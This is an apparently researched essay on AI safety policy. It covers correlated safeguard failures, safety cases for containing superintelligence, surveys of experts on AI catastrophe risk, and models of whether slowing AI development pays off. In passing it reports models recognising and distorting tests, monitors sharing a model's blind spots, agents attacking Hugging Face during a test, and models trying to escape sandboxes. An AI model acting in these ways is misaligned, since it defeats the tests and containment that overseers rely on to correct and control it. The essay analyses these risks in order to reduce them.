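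Littlewood and Strigini give a reason why software versions can fail together even when they have nothing in common. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, the next is more likely to fail too. Suppose 90% of attempts to get past three safeguards are easy to stop, and each safeguard misses 1% of them. The other 10% are hard to stop, and each safeguard misses 91% of those. Each safeguard then misses 10% of attempts overall. Even if the safeguards share no flaw, about 7.5% of all attempts get past all three, which is 75 times as many as if their failures were independent. A superintelligence would probably make nearly all of its attempts hard to stop.

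Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask the same question about alignment methods, namely whether they work as independent safety mechanisms or share failures. The experiments and incidents of the past two years suggest several common causes:

- A model that recognises tests can distort behavioural tests, and developers use the results of those tests to judge whether alignment training has worked.
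- Reasoning that people can't follow weakens live monitoring, later investigation and outside audits at once.
- A monitor built from the same model as the system it watches may share its blind spots, or find the same bad arguments convincing.
- A mistake by one contractor can leave several companies' test environments open.

Inspecting a model's activations and cutting its network connection have less in common than several monitors that all read the same reasoning, which is a reason to prefer combining safeguards as different as these.

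Small-scale testing cannot establish that safeguards are independent enough. Butler and Finelli give the example of versions of a program that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the versions were independent, two would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If the real figure were once in ten million hours, engineers could test them for 100 years, probably see no joint failure, and wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. To find out how often several safeguards fail together, developers have to test them together, which again requires an enormous number of tests.

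### How to build a safety case

Safety cases come from safety-critical industries (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). They let engineers combine test results with other evidence when testing alone cannot provide the required level of assurance. In 2024, Marie Buhl and colleagues described four parts of a safety case for AI. The case states its scope (which system, used where and by whom) and its objective, such as keeping the chance of a catastrophe below a stated figure. An argument breaks the objective into smaller claims, and evidence supports each claim.

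If a model were going to do research inside a company for a year, its developer might claim that the model cannot reach the internet, that a monitor would catch any attempt to do so, and that staff would stop the model in time. Network tests would support the first claim, staged escape attempts would support the second, and drills would show whether staff respond fast enough. Reviewers would then look for gaps. They might ask, for example, whether the model could persuade an employee to carry something out of the company for it.

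Littlewood and Strigini suggested in 1993 that a cautious assessor can count every situation in which a safety argument's assumption is false as a failure. If reviewers are 99% sure that the staged attempts resemble real ones, they cannot put the risk below 1% by this method, even if the monitor caught every attempt. If the argument needs ten such assumptions and each has its own 1% chance of being false, the figure rises to about 10%. Showing a risk of one in a million would therefore require near-certainty about the argument as well as excellent test results.

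Joshua Clymer and colleagues, also in 2024, sorted the main arguments a developer could make into four kinds. Developers cannot yet make any of these arguments for a superintelligence.

| Argument | Evidence that could support it for a present model | What is missing for a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| The system could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried | Tests of its dangerous abilities | A superintelligence would almost certainly have the abilities |
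| Safeguards would stop it if it tried | Attacks on the safeguards by people and other models | Attackers as capable as the system itself |
| It could cause a catastrophe but will not try | Alignment tests, audits and inspection | A test it cannot recognise, or a reliable way to read its aims |
| Trusted AI advisers judge it to be safe | A good record on questions that people can check | Grounds for trusting the advisers on questions that people can't check |

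The second argument is the most directly about containment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that teams of the company's strongest models continuously try to reach the internet, get past security boundaries or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. This is a much better test than having a few employees try. It shows how containment performs against the strongest attackers available today, but a developer needs to know how it would perform against the next model, which may be stronger.

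Narrower cases are more promising. A developer could try to show that a model is safe to use for a month, on one kind of work, without internet access. Reviewers could check such a case against experience before the developer relaxed any limits.

### What developers claim

Developers' published risk ratings are much less precise than this. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) rates the risk from misalignment as "low", whereas its card for Opus 5 rated it "very low". Opus 5.5 may be no worse aligned, since a more capable model with the same faults can do more damage. Without a number, outsiders can't tell whether "low" means one in 50 or one in 50,000, so no result could clearly prove the rating wrong.

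Suppose the safeguards Anthropic calls "somewhat likely" to stop a severely misaligned model fail 40% of the time. To bring the total risk down to one in a million, Anthropic would have to show that the chance of severe misalignment is below one in 400,000. The alignment tests and audits so far don't come close to supporting that figure.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

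The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the measures OpenAI wants such documents to cover. Developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, use versions of the model in training to attack their own sandboxes, and keep records that nobody can alter. They should also track how often a model recognises tests and set limits beyond which work cannot proceed. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers should review each case, any of whom could veto the run. Training should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time.

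Several of these rules respond to the summer's failures, when staff saw warnings and let the tests continue. The veto and the automatic pause are probably the most valuable, because they don't depend on anyone correctly estimating a tiny risk. These rules are good practice, but none of those in the Indian Express article sets a maximum acceptable chance of catastrophe. They also cover only reinforcement learning, although a model can also do harm once employees or customers are using it.

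By November, OpenAI was listing safety cases among the processes it had introduced. In its November post, OpenAI said that it relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring during training, because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", and more on alignment and system-level controls once the model has wider access. This is a sensible way to use the available safeguards, but some layers provide much less protection than others at any given time, so multiplying all their miss rates together would overstate the protection.

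Outsiders have no agreed standard for judging these claims. OpenAI wants international standards to supply "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. Until such definitions exist, each developer largely decides for itself how much evidence is enough.

### The comparison with aviation and nuclear power

One objection to these demands is that aviation and nuclear power also began without this kind of proof. This is true of aviation software, at least. The Airbus A320 began an era in which civil aircraft depended on digital flight controls. *Design for validation* reports that British regulators certified it even though their head of avionics admitted that they could not fully verify its software. The official guidance at the time set no numerical limit on software errors because no available method could support one with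 enough confidence, so regulators relied on good development practice and documentation.

Littlewood and Strigini thought the authorities had required a very low failure probability, found that nobody could prove it, and then accepted a method of certification that was not good enough. Other industries have had similar trouble. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related systems, recommends statistical testing for the most critical software while recognising that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. Requirements have sometimes become stricter without better evidence that systems could meet them. The protection system for Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station needed a failure probability of one in ten million each time it was called on, and by 2011 a proposed reactor design needed one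 in a billion.

The precedent is real, but those industries had advantages that developers of a superintelligence would lack. Flying became safer over decades partly because the industry survived its crashes and could study them. MIRI argues that the first serious failure of a superintelligence may be final, in which case its developers could not learn from it.

Engineers in older fields could also make up for what they did not know by building structures stronger than necessary and keeping new designs close to old ones that had worked. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this helps much less with software, which can fail from an unusual combination of events without any obvious strain. Showing that a neural network is reliable is even harder, because nobody wrote its rules and researchers cannot yet read most of them.

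British nuclear guidelines in the early 1990s told engineers never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in every 10,000 times it was needed. If a plant needed more safety than that, its designers had to add separate protection. AI developers could follow the same principle by never relying on a system's good behaviour alone to prevent a catastrophe. That is feasible for a system with a few known ways of causing disaster, such as one that controls a single valve. It is much harder for a general system that can write code, persuade people and plan, because designers would have to protect separately against dangers they had not thought of.

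A reactor or aircraft does not study its inspectors or try to defeat its own safety system, though operators make mistakes and saboteurs sometimes attack. Computer security is a closer comparison in this respect, and engineers there have a much worse record of keeping determined attackers out.

The comparison therefore works better for present AI systems than for a superintelligence, provided the developers of present systems limit the damage from failures and report what happened. Developers would need strong evidence before relying on a superintelligence, which is when that evidence is hardest to get.

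Littlewood and Strigini write that when nobody can show that a system meets its safety requirement, people can decide not to use it, use it with limited confidence, or openly accept a weaker requirement, at least at first. They regard the last option as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, which engineers should not disguise by claiming more than their evidence supports. OpenAI took a related position on 1 December 2026, when its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies should have to prove their safeguards adequate whenever a model is about to pass a set capability limit. They left open how to enforce this. They also argued that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand, so a safety case based on alignment alone would not be enough.

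## What surveys, expert reports and independent graders conclude

Nobody can yet show that a safeguard would contain a superintelligence, so people who have to make decisions now rely partly on expert judgement. Researchers collect it through surveys, forecasting panels, joint reports and company report cards. Most of these cover the chance of a catastrophe rather than safeguards specifically, so the answers combine experts' views of safeguards with their views of how soon a superintelligence might exist and what it would do.

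### What AI researchers answer in surveys

The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research project that has polled authors of papers at leading AI conferences and journals since 2016. It published the results of its 2023 survey in January 2024 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. It ran the next survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian business outlet Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses for that survey, received 2,052 responses and kept 1,580.

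In the main question, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In another, they said what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future.

| | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
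| Median probability of extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 10% |
| Mean probability | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Want more research on AI safety | 70% | 72% |
| Prefer slower progress | 35% | 34% |
| Prefer the current speed | 27% | 29% |
| Prefer faster progress | 38% | 34% |

The mean is higher than the median because a minority of researchers gave very high figures. In the later survey, about a quarter put the chance at 25% or more. Researchers broadly support safety research but split almost evenly over how fast AI should progress, so many of those who see a serious risk do not want to slow down. However, the share who wanted much slower progress rose from 5% to 9%.

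In the later survey, 83% of respondents thought AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI system with badly chosen goals. Portfolio also mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open-ended question. These results are compatible with a 10% estimate of extinction risk, since someone who gives that estimate can still worry more about harms they consider nearly certain.

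A smaller, more recent poll found more support for slowing down. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online from 1 to 9 October 2026. Nearly 40% wanted to slow the most advanced systems and another 15.7% wanted a temporary pause, Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports. Opinion may have shifted after the summer's incidents, but the two surveys sampled different people and asked different questions. With only 103 respondents, chance alone could also throw each percentage off by nearly ten points.

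### How wording changes the numbers

Aaron Scher of MIRI told the Washington State broadcaster TVW that the median view in the AI Impacts survey was "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all" (*The AI Regulation Debate*, 2026). The survey question also covered outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose power, so a respondent who gave 2% to extinction and 8% to disempowerment would have answered 10%.

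In 2023 AI Impacts asked survey respondents how likely AI was to cause human extinction or disempowerment, giving different people different versions of the question. The median answer was 5% for the general version and also 5% for a version limited to 100 years. A third version asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI. Its median was 10%, although this outcome cannot be more likely than the broader one that includes it. Nobody contradicted themselves, since different people answered each version, but the higher answer to the narrower question shows that the respondents as a group did not have a precise probability in mind.

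AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that the finding is robust because the median answer was at least 5% in all four questions about outcomes of this kind. This supports the claim that typical respondents see more than a negligible risk, but it doesn't justify treating 5% and 10% as distinct measurements.

Forecasts of dates depend even more on how the question is worded. In the later survey, the median researcher gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. For automating every occupation, the equivalent date was 2098, even though occupations are made up of tasks.

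Reporting errors add to the confusion. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, regularly surveys a group called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). One survey asked panellists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid, and the average answer was 23%. *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute first reported this as a 23% probability of rapid progress, then corrected it after criticism. A panellist who was certain that progress would be moderate would still have answered 23% if they were also certain that 23% of the panel would call it rapid.

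### Who chooses to answer

The AI Impacts surveys reached only people who publish, and leading AI companies now publish less at the conferences the surveys draw on, so these companies' staff are probably underrepresented. A more common objection is that worried researchers may be more willing to answer a survey about AI risk. In the peer-reviewed version of the 2023 paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that most groups responded at similar rates. This makes bias from differences such as where people work less likely, but nobody knows what the people who did not respond believe.

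In *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum discussion of the 2023 results, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked critics how large they thought this bias could be. About 51% of respondents in that survey gave the worst outcomes a chance of at least 10%. If such people were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, they would make up about 34% of those invited. If they were five times as likely, they would make up about 17%. So even a very strong bias would leave a substantial minority who held this view. Another participant suggested inviting about 4,000 randomly chosen researchers and paying each $100, which would probably reduce the doubt more than another very large survey.

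Self-selection can have a much bigger effect in surveys of event audiences. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience of a Harvard event on the subject a version of the AI Impacts question. Before the event began, the mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean in 2023. The question was worded slightly differently and asked more than two years later, but much of the gap probably reflects who attends such events.

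Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that asking people for a probability of extinction makes the idea seem more credible. The wording effects above support this criticism. The article also points to the survey's links with effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Those links are a reason to check the survey's method, and critics can do so because AI Impacts has published its questions, results and response rates.

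### Why informed people disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts to find out why some are more worried than others. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI ends in catastrophe.) Their answers fell into two clusters, one treating AI as a tool that people can control and the other treating it as an agent that people may be unable to control. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such concepts.

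One explanation is that learning the arguments makes experts worry more. Another is that people who find the subject implausible have little reason to read about it, while those who read about it most were already worried. A survey taken at one moment can't distinguish between these explanations.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a Forecasting Research Institute study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, tested whether discussion would reduce disagreement among 22 people with strongly opposed views. The concerned group consisted of experts in the field, and the sceptics were mainly superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%.

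The sceptics and the concerned group read each other's arguments and looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their minds. Neither group moved much towards the other. One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap between them by only about one percentage point. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would have severe negative effects on humanity in that time. Much of the dispute was therefore about how fast the world changes, which experiments on safeguards would not resolve.

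### What forecasting panels expect

LEAP's questions are narrower than those of AI Impacts. Those from 19 May to 10 June 2026 were about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, in which more than a tenth of the people alive die within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the estimates for slow and rapid progress. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, gives the overall estimates.

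| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| Experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if AI progress is slow until 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid until 2030 | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Forecasters on both sides wrote that faster progress raises the risk because policy and society have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before one this large happened.

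Another panel sounds far more alarmed. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. They judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if things carried on as usual. If those risks were independent, there would be at least an 85% chance of one or more such outcomes. But the survey's examples of catastrophe included a loss of over $100 billion, which a wave of online fraud could cause without threatening anyone's control of AI.

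The definition explains only part of the difference. LEAP also asked about a single AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, which is a lower bar. Its median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happened at all, a 25% chance that it would happen by 2031, which together imply roughly a 15% chance by 2031. The panel of 272 may have counted losses that build up over years, and its 24 risks overlap. Still, the two groups of experts gave very different estimates within months of each other.

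### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, reviews published evidence. Its second edition, released in February 2026 with contributions from more than 100 experts, concluded that technical safeguards were improving but still had significant limitations, and that nobody knew how well many of them worked in real use. It also found that it was becoming more common for AI models to distinguish tests from real use, which could let dangerous abilities go unnoticed before release.

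The report judged that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed to cause a loss of control but were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously. Its contributors agree much less about the future risk. Some experts consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and others think it unlikely but serious enough to need attention.

A review like this carries more weight than a poll because it must cite evidence and is subject to criticism from people who disagree. Its account of safeguards supports the present-day claim. But that edition came out five months before the attack on Hugging Face, so its assessment of what AI systems could do needs checking against the incidents since then.

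### Report cards for companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, grades AI companies on safety. For the July 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, seven outside reviewers examined nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator and graded the companies in each area, and the institute averaged the grades. The index covers evidence up to 3 June, before the summer's incidents became public.

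One area is "existential safety", which has four indicators. It concerns how well a company is preparing for highly advanced AI, including whether it has a strategy for aligning or controlling such systems. Future of Life Institute gave these grades:

| Company | Existential safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D | C |
| Meta | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | F | D− |
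| Alibaba Cloud | F | D− |
| xAI | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

Existential safety was the weakest area across the industry. Reviewers credited work such as Anthropic's classifiers and Google DeepMind's monitoring commitments, but called the efforts "entirely inadequate". They doubted that interpretability and reading a model's reasoning would be enough, because "detection is not prevention". They also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping promises to pause if their models approached certain danger levels.

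The grader also campaigns on the issue, which is an obvious objection to its grades. The institute runs a petition to halt the development of superintelligence, and its president, Max Tegmark, expects people to lose control of AI if the race continues unchecked. One reviewer, David Krueger, founded Evitable, a nonprofit that works on societal-scale AI risks. Another, Stuart Russell, has argued for years that current methods are unsafe. A panel of sceptics would probably have given higher grades. Because the institute keeps individual grades confidential, outsiders also can't tell whether the reviewers behind a D+ agreed or differed widely.

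Some of the low grades may partly reflect missing survey responses. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey. But Meta and Z.ai did answer and still failed. The institute bases its recommendations on facts anyone can check, such as whether a company has published a safety framework. The Index is best read as a record of what companies have promised and disclosed. An F shows that reviewers found no credible plan, but it is not direct evidence about whether a particular safeguard would fail.

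### Individual estimates

The estimates that get the most attention come from individuals. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote that there was a greater than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade. Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported this, but its opening summary says "this decade", which moves the deadline from 2036 to about 2030. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, endorsed Hubinger's figure, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Tegmark gave CBS News his own estimate, also in September 2026.

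Two more estimates come from interviews with current and former staff of leading AI companies. The nonprofit Palisade Research published the interviews, and SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes them. The last two estimates in the table come from Field's paper.

| Person | Estimate | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Above 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years |
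| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI kills all humans | Ten years |
| Max Tegmark | "Way above 50%" | People lose control, if the race is completely unfettered | A few decades |
| Geoffrey Irving | About 50% | Human extinction | Not reported |
| Neel Nanda | At least 10% | Human extinction | Not reported |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99% | Existential catastrophe | Not reported |
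| Yann LeCun | Effectively zero | Existential catastrophe | Not reported |

Averaging these numbers would be meaningless because they describe different events, over different periods and under different conditions. They also have no standard method behind them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains that each reflects a person's view of timelines, the difficulty of alignment and the quality of governance, with no past cases to check it against. Hinton himself added that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

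The people quoted are also a selected group. Palisade found its interviewees through personal contacts and acknowledges that members of safety teams are overrepresented. The news rarely covers people who think the risk is negligible. The estimates aren't independent either, because many of these people know each other and have discussed the same arguments for years. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that Christiano and METR's Ajeya Cotra, who both issued alarming warnings in the autumn, are married to each other.

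Insiders have the advantage of seeing unpublished models and internal data, as METR did at Anthropic, so a change in their views may reflect evidence that the public lacks. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Christiano, who is on OpenAI's board, said in September that he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Outsiders can't tell how much of such a warning comes from new facts until companies release the evidence, which is a reason to ask them for it.

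### How well these groups have predicted AI

Weather forecasters learn to give reliable probabilities because they find out the next day whether it rained. Nobody gets that kind of feedback about superintelligence, but we can check forecasts of AI progress.

Forecasters have mostly underestimated the speed of AI progress. In a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It did so in July 2025. In the AI Impacts surveys, the date by which machines would have an even chance of beating people at every task moved from 2061 to 2059, then to 2047 and 2042. If forecasts are unbiased, new evidence should not keep moving them in the same direction.

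Forecasters may still be underestimating the pace of AI progress. In April 2026, the longest software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time took a skilled person about 1.5 hours, by METR's measure. LEAP's median expert expected that to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. That forecast implies a doubling about every seven months, but METR had found that a closely related measure had doubled about every three months since 2024.

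Even if forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress, their estimates of catastrophe are not necessarily too low. LEAP's figures suggest that any correction would be limited, because assuming rapid progress only doubles the median expert's estimate for 2100, from 5% to 10%. Superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did, yet they gave a lower chance of catastrophe.

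Expert opinion is more useful on the present-day claim about what people have demonstrated so far. If someone had shown a safeguard to be adequate for a superintelligence, thousands of researchers would have reason to know, and rival companies would have a strong incentive to advertise it. Sceptics such as Melanie Mitchell and Yann LeCun do not point to such a safeguard and rely on other arguments.

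## Whether missing safeguards make slowing worthwhile

If nobody has a safeguard that would contain a superintelligence, that justifies slowing down only if three other conditions hold. Safety research has to make progress during the extra time. Superintelligence has to arrive later everywhere, not only at the company that slowed down. And people have to gain more from the added safety than they lose by waiting.

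### What a delay can buy

A simple model shows how much the gain depends on safety research. Suppose that adequate safeguards arrive at a constant rate of h a year, and consider only the cases in which superintelligence would otherwise have come first and caused a catastrophe. A delay of t years rescues a share

1 − e^(−ht)

of those cases. An h of 0.1 means roughly a 10% chance each year that researchers find what they need. Nobody has measured h, so the values in the table are invented.

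| Rate h | Six-week delay | Two-year delay | Ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.02 | 0.2% | 4% | 18% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 63% | 99% |

With h at 0.1, a two-year delay would reduce a 20% risk of catastrophe to about 16.4%, while a six-week delay would reduce it very little. However, the model applies to methods that nobody has found yet. A short pause can be worthwhile when people already know what to repair. Closing an open network connection, for example, may take only a few weeks.

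If no adequate safeguard is possible, h is zero. Slowing then gives people a little longer to live before the catastrophe but no chance of avoiding it. The impossibility claim therefore supports prohibition rather than slowing.

Andrea Miotti argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing by itself "would do nothing" about the threat of extinction. Miotti runs ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for governments to ban superintelligence worldwide but leave other AI development alone. In the model, he is right if h is zero or companies waste the extra time. But he gives no evidence that safety research cannot progress, and he defines superintelligence as something no human can control, which assumes the point in dispute.

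If h is above zero, a ban is a long delay whose value depends on how long it lasts. If the ban has a 5% chance of breaking down each year and h is 0.1, adequate safeguards have a two-in-three chance of arriving before it breaks down. If h is zero, the ban has to last forever, and at the same breakdown rate its chance of lasting even a century is below 1%. The impossibility claim therefore gives the strongest reason for a ban but also makes the ban least likely to succeed.

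### When there is something to study

The rate h can change from year to year. Amodei argues that slowing AI made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. Models that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can do these things, so researchers can learn from how they go wrong. He thinks "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment.

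In the model's terms, Amodei believes that h was once close to zero and is now much higher. If it has risen from 0.01 to 0.2, for example, a two-year delay would have rescued 2% of failing cases in 2023 but would rescue 33% now. A computing professor at the National University of Singapore made a similar point in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown*, saying that in 2023, warnings about loss of control were closer to thought experiments than incident reports.

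The results of the past two years support Amodei's view about slowing down now. Researchers have audited models with hidden aims, restored some of the lost ability to monitor models, and traced the reasoning that led agents to an attack. But he is too dismissive of slowing down in 2023. OpenAI ran its first weak-to-strong experiments that year using GPT-4, and researchers can work on the theory of debate without a capable model. Governments could also have used the time to train evaluators and improve computer security.

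One could also reply to his argument that developers should slow down later, when they will have even better models to study. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes roughly this position, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Once a superintelligent system exists, researchers can study it directly, rather than only its weaker predecessors, and use its abilities to speed up their work. Bostrom expects very rapid safety progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to pause for a few months or years once the system exists. In some, developers should even go faster beforehand so that this productive period comes sooner.

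Bostrom's model treats the launch as a single event and assumes the system poses no danger before then. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. If containment is unreliable, keeping a superintelligence in a laboratory for a year is already dangerous.

One version of the model adds safety tests. A system's chance of failing each test equals its risk of causing a catastrophe, so a system with a 30% risk fails 30% of the time. These tests improve the decision because the developer can launch sooner if the system passes and wait longer if it fails. But a system that recognised the tests could pass them all. Bostrom says testing helps only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results.

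Paul Christiano favors slowing down at both stages. According to the summary of his lectures in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management they would need to slow down later. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. His plan is compatible with Bostrom's view that the last months are the most productive for safety research. It also prepares for the possibility that companies cannot stop then unless they have learned how beforehand.

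### How fast AI is speeding up its own development

The value of preparing early depends on how suddenly those last months arrive. More than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, examined this in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). They define an intelligence explosion as years of AI progress compressed into months or less. Only a few thousand people now work on the most advanced systems. An AI system that could do their jobs would be easy to copy, so it could add the equivalent of millions more workers. The copies would then help build better successors, which would enlarge the workforce again.

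Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that the researchers wrote in a personal capacity. She adds that some tentative extrapolations in the paper have AI automating months-long research projects by mid-2028. According to InfoCom, a Greek technology site, the paper also discusses what could prevent an explosion: limits on computer hardware, work that is hard to automate and diminishing returns from research. Preliminary evidence suggests that the feedback could overcome the last two, according to GovAI's summary of the paper. More researchers, human or artificial, would still need chips for their experiments.

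In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) shows that the most extreme form of growth is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest. He focuses on the generation time, which is how long one pass through the feedback loop takes. Suppose each generation of AI is twice as capable as the one before. If every generation takes six months, capability grows fourfold a year, which is fast but steady. If each takes half as long as the last (six months, three months, six weeks and so on), infinitely many generations would fit into one year. But if no generation can take less than a month, perhaps because training takes that long, growth never becomes infinite, though it could still exceed a thousandfold a year, far too fast for people to keep up.

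Ord's result gives efforts to slow AI development a clear target, the time between generations. A rule that set a minimum time and required checks before each new generation would prevent the runaway case, even if nobody knew how strong the feedback was.

Others doubt that the feedback will be strong. David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that predictions of rapid self-improvement rest on growth assumptions with too little support. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 AI researchers, in which academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than company staff. Company staff see more of the evidence, but they also work among people who believe in explosive growth and may profit from it.

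The best measurement so far is METR's November estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at about 1.9 times the earlier rate. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this surprised informed people, including METR's own team. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz explains that the results for released models alone could reflect a single jump with Claude Mythos, but those for unreleased models show progress still accelerating.

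He adds that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The measurement does not establish this, because an explosion requires speed to keep rising, not just to double and stay there, and METR has observed the rise for only about a year. Still, the evidence is a reason to prepare for acceleration and not to count on any particular bottleneck to stop it.

At 1.9 times the earlier rate, two years' worth of progress takes less than 13 months, so limiting companies to the earlier rate would add about 11 months. If h is 0.1, that would prevent about 9% of failures. If progress were ten times as fast as the earlier rate, the same limit would add nearly 22 months and prevent about 16%.

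These figures assume that safety research continues at its old pace. If AI speeds it up as much as everything else, h rises too, and every month of delay is worth more. But a delay is also less necessary, because safety research would have kept pace anyway. Companies could gain more by moving AI systems from capability research to safety research. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues favour this kind of pacing if automated research reaches a level likely to cause severe risks.

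### When a rival keeps going

A delay by one company may let another finish first. Suppose a careful developer's system would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe and a careless rival's would carry 40%. The careful developer is certain to finish first if it does not delay, and only it would use any safeguards that researchers find in the meantime. With h at 0.1, a two-year delay lowers the careful developer's risk to 16.4%. If the delay also gives the rival a chance q of finishing first, the total risk is

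(1 − q) × 16.4% + q × 40%.

This is more than the original 20% when q is above about 15%. The table gives the corresponding limit on q for other delays, also using invented numbers.

| Careful developer's delay | Its risk after the delay | Rival's chance of finishing first at which the delay stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 19.8% | 1% |
| One year | 18.1% | 9% |
| Two years | 16.4% | 15% |
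| Ten years | 7.4% | 39% |

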